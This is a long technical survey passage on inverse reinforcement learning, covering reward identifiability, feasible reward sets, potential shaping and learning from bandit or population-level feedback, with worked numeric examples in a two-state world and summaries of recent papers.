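Sometimes the only summary of a run is its total reward. If the learner can also see the trajectory, it can work out the step rewards from these totals by regression. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies the case where the trajectory is hidden too. The learner doesn't know the dynamics. It chooses a policy, runs it and sees only the total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

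To compare two actions in some state, this learner can run two policies that differ only there. The difference between their average totals is

Q × (value of the first action − value of the second),

where Q is the probability that a run reaches the state. If Q is 1% and one action is better by 0.1, the averages differ by only 0.001, and detecting that takes on the order of a million runs. A learner that could see the trajectories would compare only the runs that reached the state. It would need on the order of 100 of those, or 10,000 runs in all.

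Zhuo and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state, it tries every action, taking random actions beforehand to reach the state and the best actions found so far afterwards. It discards actions whose average totals are clearly too low, then repeats the whole process with twice the precision. With A actions, k possible states at each step, H steps and T runs, the total return lost is at most about

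(Ak)^H √T,

leaving out smaller factors. Testing every policy separately would give A^(Hk/2) √T. With two actions, 20 states and five steps, the factor in front of √T falls from about 10¹⁵ to about 10⁸, although with only two states per step the new bound is the higher one.

Zhuo and colleagues proved that, on some tasks, no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with two states per step, every learner's total loss over T runs of such a task is at least on the order of A^(H/2) √T. For two actions and 20 steps, the factor A^(H/2) is 1,024, so reducing the average loss to 0.1 per run takes on the order of 100 million runs. This bound does not apply to the running example if the learner knows that actions always succeed, because it can then work out the path of any deterministic policy without seeing it.

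Problems are easier when runs pass through the states in one direction. For instance, a seller with k items can only run down the stock. If the learner also knows which actions are more likely to preserve the stock, the loss is about (HA)^k √T, so the exponent is the number of items instead of the number of steps. In a test of this kind, where the learner had to accept or reject each offer as it arrived, the algorithm performed about as well as UCB-VI, a leading method that is given every state, action and reward.

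### Counting people without following them

A population count summarises many runs at once. Suppose a very large population lives in the two-state world, everyone follows the same fixed policy, and an observer knows the share of people in state 2 at each time, mₜ. The next share is made up of those who move there and those who stay:

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − mₜ)p + mₜ(1 − q) = p + (1 − p − q)mₜ.

If the observer plots each share against the one before it, the points therefore lie on a straight line. It takes two different points to determine the line, which then gives both p and q.

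Suppose half the people are in each state in both snapshots. The equation then reduces to p = q, and any common probability from 0 to 1 fits. Nobody could be moving, or everyone could be switching states at every step. A third snapshot would show the same shares and add no information.

Now suppose everyone starts in state 1, and the next two snapshots both show a share of 0.8 in state 2. The first change gives p = 0.8. The second requires 0.8 = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8(1 − q), so q = 0.2. The shares then stay constant, so every later snapshot repeats the second equation. An observer who arrived one step later would learn only that p = 4q, as from long-run averages. If people may change their policy over time, as in the FAIL example, each later step also shows only that p = 4q at that step.

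The initial split between states also affects precision. With 1,000 people who all start in state 1, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.013. If 75% of them start in state 2 instead, the two points on the line are so close together that the standard error is about 0.28.

In a finite population, a long series of exact counts could distinguish the original demonstrator's probabilities from the sluggish demonstrator's, provided that the same people remain and choose independently. Once the distribution of 1,000 people has settled, the count in state 2 still varies around 800, typically by about 13. Successive counts are uncorrelated if people move with the original demonstrator's probabilities, but have a correlation of 0.5 if they move with the sluggish demonstrator's probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1. The shares of a very large population vary too little for this to work.

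With n states, there are n(n − 1) unknown transition probabilities, and each pair of successive snapshots gives n − 1 equations. The observer therefore generally needs n pairs whose starting shares are linearly independent. These snapshots determine the transitions, but recovering the policy also requires known actions with distinguishable effects.

### When people respond to the crowd

A *mean-field game* models a very large population of identical agents who each respond to the distribution of the others over the states. For example, drivers avoid busy roads, and social media users follow popular topics. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to how the distribution changes, and the distribution changes that way because everyone follows the policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) identifies the second condition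 as the difference between such an equilibrium and a single agent's optimum.

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) treats the whole population as one decision-maker. Its state is the distribution of people, its action is the full table of switching probabilities, and its reward is the population's average reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then applies as usual.

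They tested this on 406 Twitter users, whose posts they sorted into 15 topics for each hour from 9 a.m. to midnight over 27 days. After training on 21 days, the model predicted the other six from each day's starting distribution. Its error was lower than that of vector autoregression, a standard forecasting method, by 58% for the final hour and by 40% averaged over the day. The learned reward favoured moving to topics that were already popular. But the training data included measured switching probabilities, so the result doesn't show that counts alone are enough.

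*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a population behaves like one decision-maker only if its members fully cooperate. Otherwise, treating it as one biases the inferred reward. Suppose state 1 is worth nothing and state 2 is worth 0.8 − m, where m is the share of people in state 2. Selfish people keep moving to state 2 until it is no better than state 1, which happens at m = 0.8. A population that maximised its average reward, m(0.8 − m), would stop at m = 0.4.

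An observer who sees a share of 0.8 and assumes that it maximises m(v − m) will infer that v is 1.6, twice the true value. The observer would therefore expect a toll of 0.4 on state 2 to reduce the share there to 0.6, when it would actually fall to 0.4.

The problem is harder if people are partly unselfish. If each person takes account of a fraction k of the cost they impose on others, the share settles at v/(1 + k). A share of 0.8 then fits v = 0.8 with k = 0, v = 1.2 with k = 0.5, and v = 1.6 with k = 1. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) shows when an observer can recover both altruism and labour costs from equilibrium behaviour. It leaves population-level data to future work and warns that different combinations of preferences and other parameters may produce similar behaviour.

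Chen and colleagues' remedy is to hold the observed changes in the population fixed and look for an individual reward that makes the demonstrated policy a best response to them. They tested this individual-level method on five simulated games with 100 agents each. In the three non-cooperative games, it came close to the demonstrators' performance, while the population-level method had larger errors. Both methods did well in the two cooperative games, but the individual-level method needed less data because each game supplies 100 individual trajectories and only one population path. Those individual trajectories include actions, so the method doesn't help an observer who has only counts.

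In *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) work from counts alone, assuming the game is known except for a few parameters. They call two parameter values *consistent* if both give the observations the same probability distribution, and a family of games *identifiable* if no two different values are consistent. In the crowding example, v is identifiable when people are known to be selfish and v lies between 0 and 1, but the pair v and k is not identifiable.

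Lambrecht and Laurière proved that a family is identifiable if, for any given population behaviour, the best responses under different parameter values produce different snapshots. This condition is stricter than necessary. The crowding example with selfish people fails it, because when 30% are in state 2, the best response is to go there whether v is 0.5 or 0.8. They leave open the search for more general conditions.

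The "common noise" in their title consists of shocks, such as bad weather, that affect everyone at once. These shocks make the population's path random, but they can also help the observer. In the two-state world, a shock that drove many people out of state 2 would supply a new point on the line. The main difficulty is computation, since each candidate parameter value has its own equilibrium. Lambrecht and Laurière train a single policy network that takes the parameters as an input, so solving one enlarged game yields the equilibria for all values. They then use simulations to estimate how likely the observed snapshots are under each value, and apply Bayes' rule to get the posterior.

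In a simulated game about crowding near a beach bar, Lambrecht and Laurière's method accurately recovered the one unknown reward parameter from 100 observed population paths, even with snapshots at only five of the 20 time steps. In another game, on a 3-by-3 grid of districts, it recovered the pattern of the districts' nine attraction levels from a single path, although the strength of people's aversion to crowds was also unknown. It beat an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' older method in both games, even though the older method was also given actions. However, the older method was not designed for shocks, and the simulated populations followed exactly the kind of game that the new method assumes. Lambrecht and Laurière also applied their method to public data from the French electricity market, but they describe that model as deliberately stylised and do not claim that it predicts the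 market.

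## Which rewards fit a known policy

Even an observer who knows a policy exactly, along with the dynamics and the discount factor, can't work out which reward produced it. The set of rewards that fit the policy depends on the *behavioural model*, the observer's assumption about how a reward gives rise to a policy. The original demonstrator in the two-state world moves with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. If its reward depends only on the state, it must be indifferent between the two states under a model of exact optimality, but must prefer state 2 under an entropy-regularised model.

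### Exactly optimal demonstrators

Any constant reward, including the zero reward in Ng and Russell's method, fits any behaviour, because every policy then has the same return. Another reward that always fits gives 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state and 0 for any other action, so copying the demonstrator receives the maximum reward at every step.

Rewarding the demonstrator's actions by a different positive amount in each state can make another policy better, although Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive amounts would work. Suppose the strict demonstrator, which always moves in state 1 and always stays in state 2, received 3 for moving from state 1, 1 for staying in state 2, and 0 for any other action. With γ = 0.9, its discounted total starting from state 1 would be 12. It would get 15.8 if it moved in both states, because it would keep returning to state 1 and collecting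 the 3 again.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits an exactly optimal agent in runs of fixed length. For discounted runs with no fixed end, it becomes

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s,a).

V(s) can be any number for each state. A(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the others. V(s) is then the best return available from state s, and A(s,a) is the return the agent would lose by taking action a there. Rewards of this form, usually limited in size, make up the *feasible reward set*.

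For the strict demonstrator, the formula has four adjustable numbers: V for each state, and A for staying in state 1 and for moving from state 2. The reward function also has four numbers, so the policy imposes no equations on them, only two inequalities. Suppose each step in state 2 gives a reward of 1 and each move reduces the reward by k. The strict policy is then optimal for any k between −0.47 and 9. Moving from state 1 is worthwhile for k up to 9 because it leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. If k were below −0.47, each move would add more than 0.47 to the reward, and the agent would go back and forth forever.

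Ties aside, every reward makes exactly one of the world's four deterministic policies optimal. Knowing the policy therefore narrows the rewards to one of four unbounded regions.

The original demonstrator is harder to explain as exactly optimal. An exactly optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, and the proportions carry no information about the reward. Since the demonstrator uses both actions in both states, A must be zero everywhere. A reward that depends only on the state must then be the same in both states, so an agent that spends 80% of its time in state 2 would have no preference for that state.

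### Entropy-regularised demonstrators

For an entropy-regularised agent, the proportions do carry information. If λ is the weight of its bonus for randomness, choosing one action four times as often as another means that it is better by λ log 4. Cao and colleagues used this to describe every reward that fits. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

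f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

One half of the proof shows that every reward that fits the policy must have the form in the formula. The agent takes each action with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking logarithms and solving for f gives the formula, with V in place of v.

The other half starts from an arbitrary v, defines f by the formula, and checks that the agent's true value function V equals v. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting f into the equation for V gives

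exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

Let m be the lowest value of g. Every exponent on the right is at least γm, so their exponential average is too, and m ≥ γm. Because γ is less than 1, m can't be negative. The same argument for the highest value, M, gives M ≤ γM, so M can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent's policy is π.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one for each state.

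The table applies the formula to the original demonstrator, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Each pair in the headings lists v for states 1 and 2.

| Step | Probability | Reward, v = (0, 0) | Reward, v = (0, 10) | Reward, v = (16.09, 17.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | 0 |
| State 1, move | 0.8 | −0.223 | −9.223 | 0 |
| State 2, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.777 | 1.540 |
| State 2, move | 0.2 | −1.609 | 8.391 | 1.540 |

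With v = (0, 0), future values are zero, so Q equals the reward. The exponentials of −1.609 and −0.223 are 0.2 and 0.8, the demonstrator's probabilities.

With v = (0, 10), arriving in state 2 adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to an action's value. In state 1, staying is worth −1.609 and moving is worth −9.223 + 9 = −0.223, as before. In state 2, staying is worth 0.777 + 9 = 9.777 and moving is worth 8.391. Subtracting the state's value of 10 from each gives −0.223 and −1.609, so the agent again stays with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2.

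The first two rewards suggest very different motives. The first gives the agent positive reward for moving from state 1 and for staying in state 2. The second heavily penalises moving from state 1 and gives its highest reward for moving from state 2, which the agent does only a fifth of the time. The third has the most natural interpretation, that the agent prefers being in state 2, but nothing in the policy is evidence for it over the other two.

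The ambiguity arises because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Under the first reward, all of the difference is immediate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards *myopic*. They proved that fitting a policy to recorded actions by maximum likelihood, as behavioural cloning does, is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with the logarithms of the candidate policies as candidate rewards. Without some restriction on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning may therefore add nothing to cloning.

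Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the variant of GAIL with a specially structured critic, has the same difficulty. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that if training succeeds completely, the critic scores each step by log π(a|s), the first reward in the table. Separating that score into a reward and a value for the future requires further assumptions.

### Potential shaping

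The terms that contain v were already familiar from reinforcement learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell studied *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. They proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Over a whole run, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

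Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), so all runs from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, and no policy gains an advantage over another.

Cao and colleagues' formula applies potential shaping to the myopic reward, with Φ = −v. The first two rewards in the table differ by such a shaping. Suppose an agent in state 1 moves to state 2 and straight back. The first reward gives a discounted total of −0.223 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −1.67. The second gives −9.223 + 0.9 × 8.391, which is also −1.67.

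Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that shaping a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues proved that, for an entropy-regularised agent in a known environment, any two rewards that produce the same policy differ only by shaping. This isn't true of exactly optimal agents, because the reward for an action they never take can also be lowered by any amount without changing their policy.

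Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous states and actions in runs of fixed length. In this setting, two rewards give the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ only by shaping, apart from any differences in situations that never arise.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further ambiguity when the reward can also depend on the next state. If half of all moves fail, a reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, so both rewards fit the same policies in that environment. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number. In the original two-state world, a reward of this kind has eight numbers and the policy still supplies only two numbers, so six remain free instead of two.

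### The same result in economics

Economists had reached this conclusion nearly two decades earlier. In *dynamic discrete choice* models, which they use to study decisions such as which job offer to accept, the agent always picks the best option. The observer can't predict the choice perfectly because each option also has a temporary appeal that only the agent knows. According to Kang, a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar shows that two reward functions give the same choice probabilities in such a model only if they differ by a function of the state, in the way that shaping allows.

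Their theorem applies to entropy-regularised agents because the two models make the same predictions. Suppose the private appeal of each action is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale 1 and mean 0. The probability that action a is best is then exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all actions, and the average value of the best action is the logarithm of that sum. These are the equations of an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1.

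When the original demonstrator stays in state 1, it may be choosing at random, or it may have a reason to stay that the observer can't see. The observer can't tell which from records of states and actions, however long the records are.

### Estimating the feasible set

Many algorithms choose one reward from the feasible set by a rule such as maximum entropy. Metelli and colleagues estimate the whole set and leave the choice until later. They assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, that its policy is known, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer doesn't know the dynamics, but can try any action in any state at any time step and see the next state.

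The estimated set is within ε of the true one if, for every reward in either set, the other set contains a reward that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and time step. Small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in the set, because slightly adjusting a reward can offset a slightly wrong transition probability.

An error in a transition probability can affect the rewards of up to H later steps, so the probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H. That takes on the order of H²/ε² samples for each state, action and time step. With S states, A actions and H time steps, the total is about

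H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The extra S appears because the set contains many rewards, and the estimated probabilities must be good enough for the one most sensitive to errors. Sampling everything equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and Metelli and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

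The guarantee has large constants. For ten-step runs of the two-state world, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about six million samples. Someone who already knew that the outcomes are deterministic would need four samples.

Restricting the form of the reward can make the set of rewards that fit a policy harder to estimate. To adapt one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, suppose the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to a sunny place with probability 0.51 and a rainy one otherwise, when another action would give even odds. If the reward depends only on the place, sun must be worth at least as much as rain. An observer who estimates the probability as 0.49 will conclude the opposite. Rewards of 1 for sun and −1 for rain belong to the true set, but the nearest pair in the estimated set is 0 and 0, at a distance of 1. Any estimate below 0.5 gives the same distance, even if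 the estimation error is small. If the reward could also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the chosen action would explain the behaviour while leaving the rewards for sun and rain unchanged.

An observer who wants a single reward and assumes its form can learn much faster. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study entropy-regularised agents whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They assume that no combination of the features amounts to shaping, so only one set of weights fits best. With n recorded runs, the squared error in the weights and the mismatch between the demonstrator's runs and the learner's both fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier analyses had guaranteed only 1/√n for the mismatch. When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is among the candidates, no method can beat the 1/n rate for the weights.

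Their error measure gives more importance to the weights that affect behaviour most. Suppose the two-state world has no discounting and its only feature is the number of steps that end in state 2. The true weight is log 4, about 1.39. One run of 100 steps gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.25, and 100 runs reduce this to 0.025.

Another feature could count 1 for each move from state 1 to state 2 and −1 for each move back. In a run that starts in state 1, these moves cancel in pairs, so the feature's total is always 0 or 1. Only the last action carries information about the feature's weight, and estimating that weight to the same precision takes about 100 times as many runs. The rate is still 1/n, but it is far less useful when a feature is nearly a shaping reward.

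### Comparing records by what they leave open

Skalse and Abate's general method for comparing data sources treats each source as a function that takes a reward and returns the data that unlimited observation would produce. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and these groups partition the set of all possible rewards. One source is at least as informative as another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. Anything computed from the data, such as an average, is therefore at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data.

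The table shows how many numbers in the reward are free for each of several records of the two-state world. The reward depends on the state and action, so it has four numbers in all.

| What the observer knows | Free numbers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward of every three-step run from state 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| How often judges of known consistency prefer each of those runs to each other | 1 | A constant added to every reward |
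| An entropy-regularised agent's policy, with λ known | 2 | Shaping |
| The ranking of all policies by return | 3 | Shaping and the scale |
| Only an entropy-regularised agent's share of time in state 2, with λ known | 3 | Shaping and how often the agent moves |
| The strict demonstrator's policy, if it is exactly optimal | 4 | Everything allowed by two inequalities |

The first four rows form a sequence in which each record is strictly more informative than the next. Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of shaping, with v = c/(1 − γ) in every state. Skalse and Abate proved the result behind the fourth row, which is that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave the average reward for each state and action the same.

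Counting free numbers isn't enough to compare the fourth and fifth rows, because neither record contains the information in the other. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking but changes how an entropy-regularised agent behaves. The time spent in state 2 doesn't even determine the best policy. An agent that moves with probability 0.01 in state 1 and 0.0025 in state 2 spends 80% of its time in state 2, as the original demonstrator does. But any reward that fits this agent makes it best never to move, while any reward that fits the demonstrator makes the strict policy best.

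Missing action labels can also enlarge the groups. If we add a third action, *ride*, that has the same effect as *move*, the reward has six numbers. A full demonstration gives four probabilities, which leaves two numbers free. A state-only demonstration gives only two probabilities, the chance of leaving each state, so four numbers remain free. The two extra free numbers correspond to the agent's preference for or against riding in each state.

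A third common behavioural model, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that the agent computes the ordinary optimal value of each action, as if it would make no mistakes later, and then chooses among them with some noise. If the amount of noise is known, the action probabilities again determine how much worse each action is than the best one. The value of each state remains free, which leaves one free number per state, as for an entropy-regularised agent.

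### When the ambiguity is harmless

A learner seldom needs the reward for its own sake, so Skalse and Abate apply the same test to uses of the reward. Rewards can also be grouped by whether they lead to the same result in a task such as planning. A record is good enough for the task if each of the record's groups lies inside one of the task's groups.

For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner acts in the same environment, with the same dynamics and discount factor. Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of the policies or the gaps between them. Under all three rewards in the earlier table, the strict policy is best and earns 2.77 more from state 1 than the original demonstrator's policy. A learner can therefore improve on the demonstrator without knowing which reward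 is the real one.

Exactly optimal demonstrators need more care, because a learner that infers a constant reward has no reason to prefer any action. Skalse and Abate say a reward fits only if the demonstrator's actions are the only optimal ones, unless the demonstrator is known to use just some of the optimal actions. In their main case, the demonstrator uses every optimal action, so A(s,a) must be strictly positive for every action it avoids. A constant reward then fits only a demonstrator that uses all its actions, and all rewards that fit a given demonstrator have the same optimal policies.

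Rewards that share an optimal policy can still rank the other policies differently. The strict policy is optimal whether the penalty for each move is 0 or 8. Suppose a learner in state 1 can't follow it and has to choose between always moving and always staying. Always staying earns 0. Always moving earns 4.7 if there is no penalty and −75 if the penalty is 8.

Rewards that were equivalent in one environment can lead to different policies in a new one. If the discount factor fell to zero, an entropy-regularised agent with the first reward in the earlier table would still move from state 1 with probability 0.8, while an agent with the second reward would move with probability 0.0005.

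## Extra observations that narrow down the reward

An observer can tell some of the fitting rewards apart by watching the demonstrator in new circumstances. For example, three of the rewards that fit the original demonstrator when γ is 0.9 imply different behaviour when γ falls to 0. The myopic reward is the logarithm of each action's probability. A *lopsided reward* gives −9.2 for moving from state 1 and 8.4 for moving from state 2. A *state reward* gives 1.54 for any step taken in state 2 and 0 for any step taken in state 1.

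| Reward | Probability of moving from state 1 | Probability of moving from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lopsided | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| State | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An observer who chose the wrong reward would make bad predictions, but could soon identify the right reward by watching the agent with γ = 0.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward

For any reward that fits, let D be the value of state 2 minus the value of state 1 when γ is 0.9. D is 0 for the myopic reward, 10 for the lopsided reward and 1.54 for the state reward. D determines the whole reward, up to a constant added to every number.

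A change in the discount factor reveals D. If γ falls from 0.9 to g, the shaping terms in the reward no longer cancel. Each arrival in state 2 then costs the agent (0.9 − g)D more than an arrival in state 1. The odds of moving from state 1, which were 4 to 1, become

4 exp(−(0.9 − g)D).

An observer who sees these odds for any other discount factor can solve for D.

Cao and colleagues proved the general result. Suppose two entropy-regularised agents have the same reward but different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or different dynamics. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

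w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a change in the reward that leaves one agent's behaviour as it was. A change that affects neither agent must have both forms at once, and the condition ensures that only a constant does.

The two-state world meets this condition whenever the discount factors differ. Let d = w(2) − w(1) and d̃ = w̃(2) − w̃(1). The equations for staying give (1 − γ)d = (1 − γ̃)d̃, and comparing staying with moving in state 1 gives γd = γ̃d̃. Adding these gives d = d̃, so (γ − γ̃)d = 0 and therefore d = 0. The condition also holds if both agents have γ = 0.9 but half of one agent's moves fail.

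Cao and colleagues tested the result on a random world with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy but not the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the errors were about ten times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the two agents share a reward, which is doubtful if they are people with different tastes. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so a mismatch often leaves the equations with no solution. The assumption can also fail when the dynamics differ, because if an agent cares about where its actions lead, the average reward for the same action changes with its chances of success.

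The environments must also differ enough. If the state reward is the true one and the other agent's discount factor is 0.89, this agent moves from state 1 with probability 0.7975 instead of 0.8. To find D, the observer divides the difference in log odds by 0.01, which multiplies any error by 100. If the observer estimates the original demonstrator's probabilities as 0.81 and 0.19 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, D comes out as 7.9 instead of 1.54. The observer concludes that each move from state 1 carries a penalty of 5.7, when there is actually no penalty. If the other agent's discount factor were 0, the same mistake would give D = 1.61. Reaching that precision with a discount factor of 0.89 would take thousands of times as many observations.

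### Testing whether the demonstrators are different enough

Checking the value-distinguishing condition directly is awkward in a large world. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a test that a computer can run. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of next-state probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

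[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank counts the independent columns. There are 2n columns, one for each state's value to each demonstrator, and the unknown constant always accounts for one missing rank. Each further demonstrator adds n to the required rank.

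Estimated dynamics complicate the test, because small errors can turn a deficient matrix into one with full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The smallest is zero because of the constant. If the second smallest, σ, satisfies

σ > ε √(2A) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where A is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition table, then the true matrix passes the test too. In the two-state world, σ is 0.81 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0, which tolerates an ε of up to 0.45. For 0.9 and 0.89, σ is 0.007 and the tolerance is only 0.004.

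Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 random worlds with 18 states, and all had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 cells, either from two demonstrators with different discount factors or from two whose moves went in unintended directions at different rates.

Some rewards cannot be identified, no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any world with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that nothing else affects. An agent gets the same sunshine whatever it does, so we can't infer from its choices how much it enjoys sunshine.

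Despite this ambiguity, a reward that fits the known demonstrators will also predict behaviour in a new environment if a demonstrator from that environment would add no further information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for this. In a grid where a random wind pushed the agent, four demonstrators with different winds were enough to predict behaviour under other wind distributions, although they did not determine the reward.

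Another test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, and observing two firms facing different amounts of variation gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 required. Their behaviour was still enough to predict how a firm facing much more variation would behave. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the two firms' behaviour determined all three weights exactly.

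### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for a suitable second demonstrator. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for exactly optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state. The behavior of such agents never reveals the scale of their rewards or a constant added to all of them, so Amin and Singh set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and tried to find the rest.

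If the experimenter can choose any dynamics, the procedure has two stages.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Keep the preferred states and repeat until one is left. Do the same for the worst state.
2. **Measure the others with gambles.** In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

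If an agent is indifferent between its present state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state, it values its present state at 0.3. Each experiment can test all the states at once, and it halves the range of possible values. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, finding the best state takes seven experiments, finding the worst takes seven, and the gambles take seven more.

Few experimenters have this much freedom. A psychologist studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule in which the experimenter chooses the available environment where even the agent's least informative response would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. They prove that this rule eliminates nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

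Their maze example shows why more than one environment is needed. An agent that always takes the shortest path to cell x may also value cell y and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is only 4 can show whether the agent would settle for y. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. Across 100 mazes and several settings of Ng and Russell's method, the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 in at least one cell.

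### Assuming that the reward stays constant

An observer without a second environment can instead make assumptions about the reward, such as that it stays the same throughout a run of known length. An agent taking its last step has no future to consider, so it behaves as if γ were 0. In a two-step run of the two-state world, all three rewards from the opening example predict moving with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on the first step, but their predictions for the last step differ, as the table shows.

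Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that such behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant when the dynamics are deterministic. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and to runs that end with a known final reward. In a deterministic world, the behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has a run of at least d + 1 steps. The two-state world therefore needs a run of only two steps.

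The method fails if the observer is wrong about how the run ends. Suppose the agent has the state reward and also receives a bonus of 1.54 for finishing in state 2. The agent then moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on every step, including the last. An observer who doesn't know about the bonus will infer the myopic reward and conclude that the agent prefers particular actions, when it prefers state 2.

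Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, allow the reward to change during a run but assume that it changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. It extends each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

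The algorithm needs a lot of data. In a 5-by-5 grid with runs of 50 steps and five true changes, it found all five from 8 million recorded runs. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. With less data, more policies could have produced the runs, so a simpler reward can explain them. The assumption can also mislead when the data are perfect. In the example with the hidden bonus, the algorithm would find no changes and could return the myopic reward.

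Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features. They learned rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in grids with barriers or with cells that trapped the agent. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the true reward and better than those of two earlier methods. This test started from the exact policy, so it doesn't show how well the method would transfer with limited data.

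### Assuming that only the state matters

Another common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Under this assumption, the state reward is the only one that fits the original demonstrator, up to a constant. Actions that earn the same immediate reward can differ only in where they lead, so the odds of 4 to 1 in state 1 must come from the difference in value, D. This gives 0.9D = log 4, or D = 1.54, and the odds in state 2 give the same answer.

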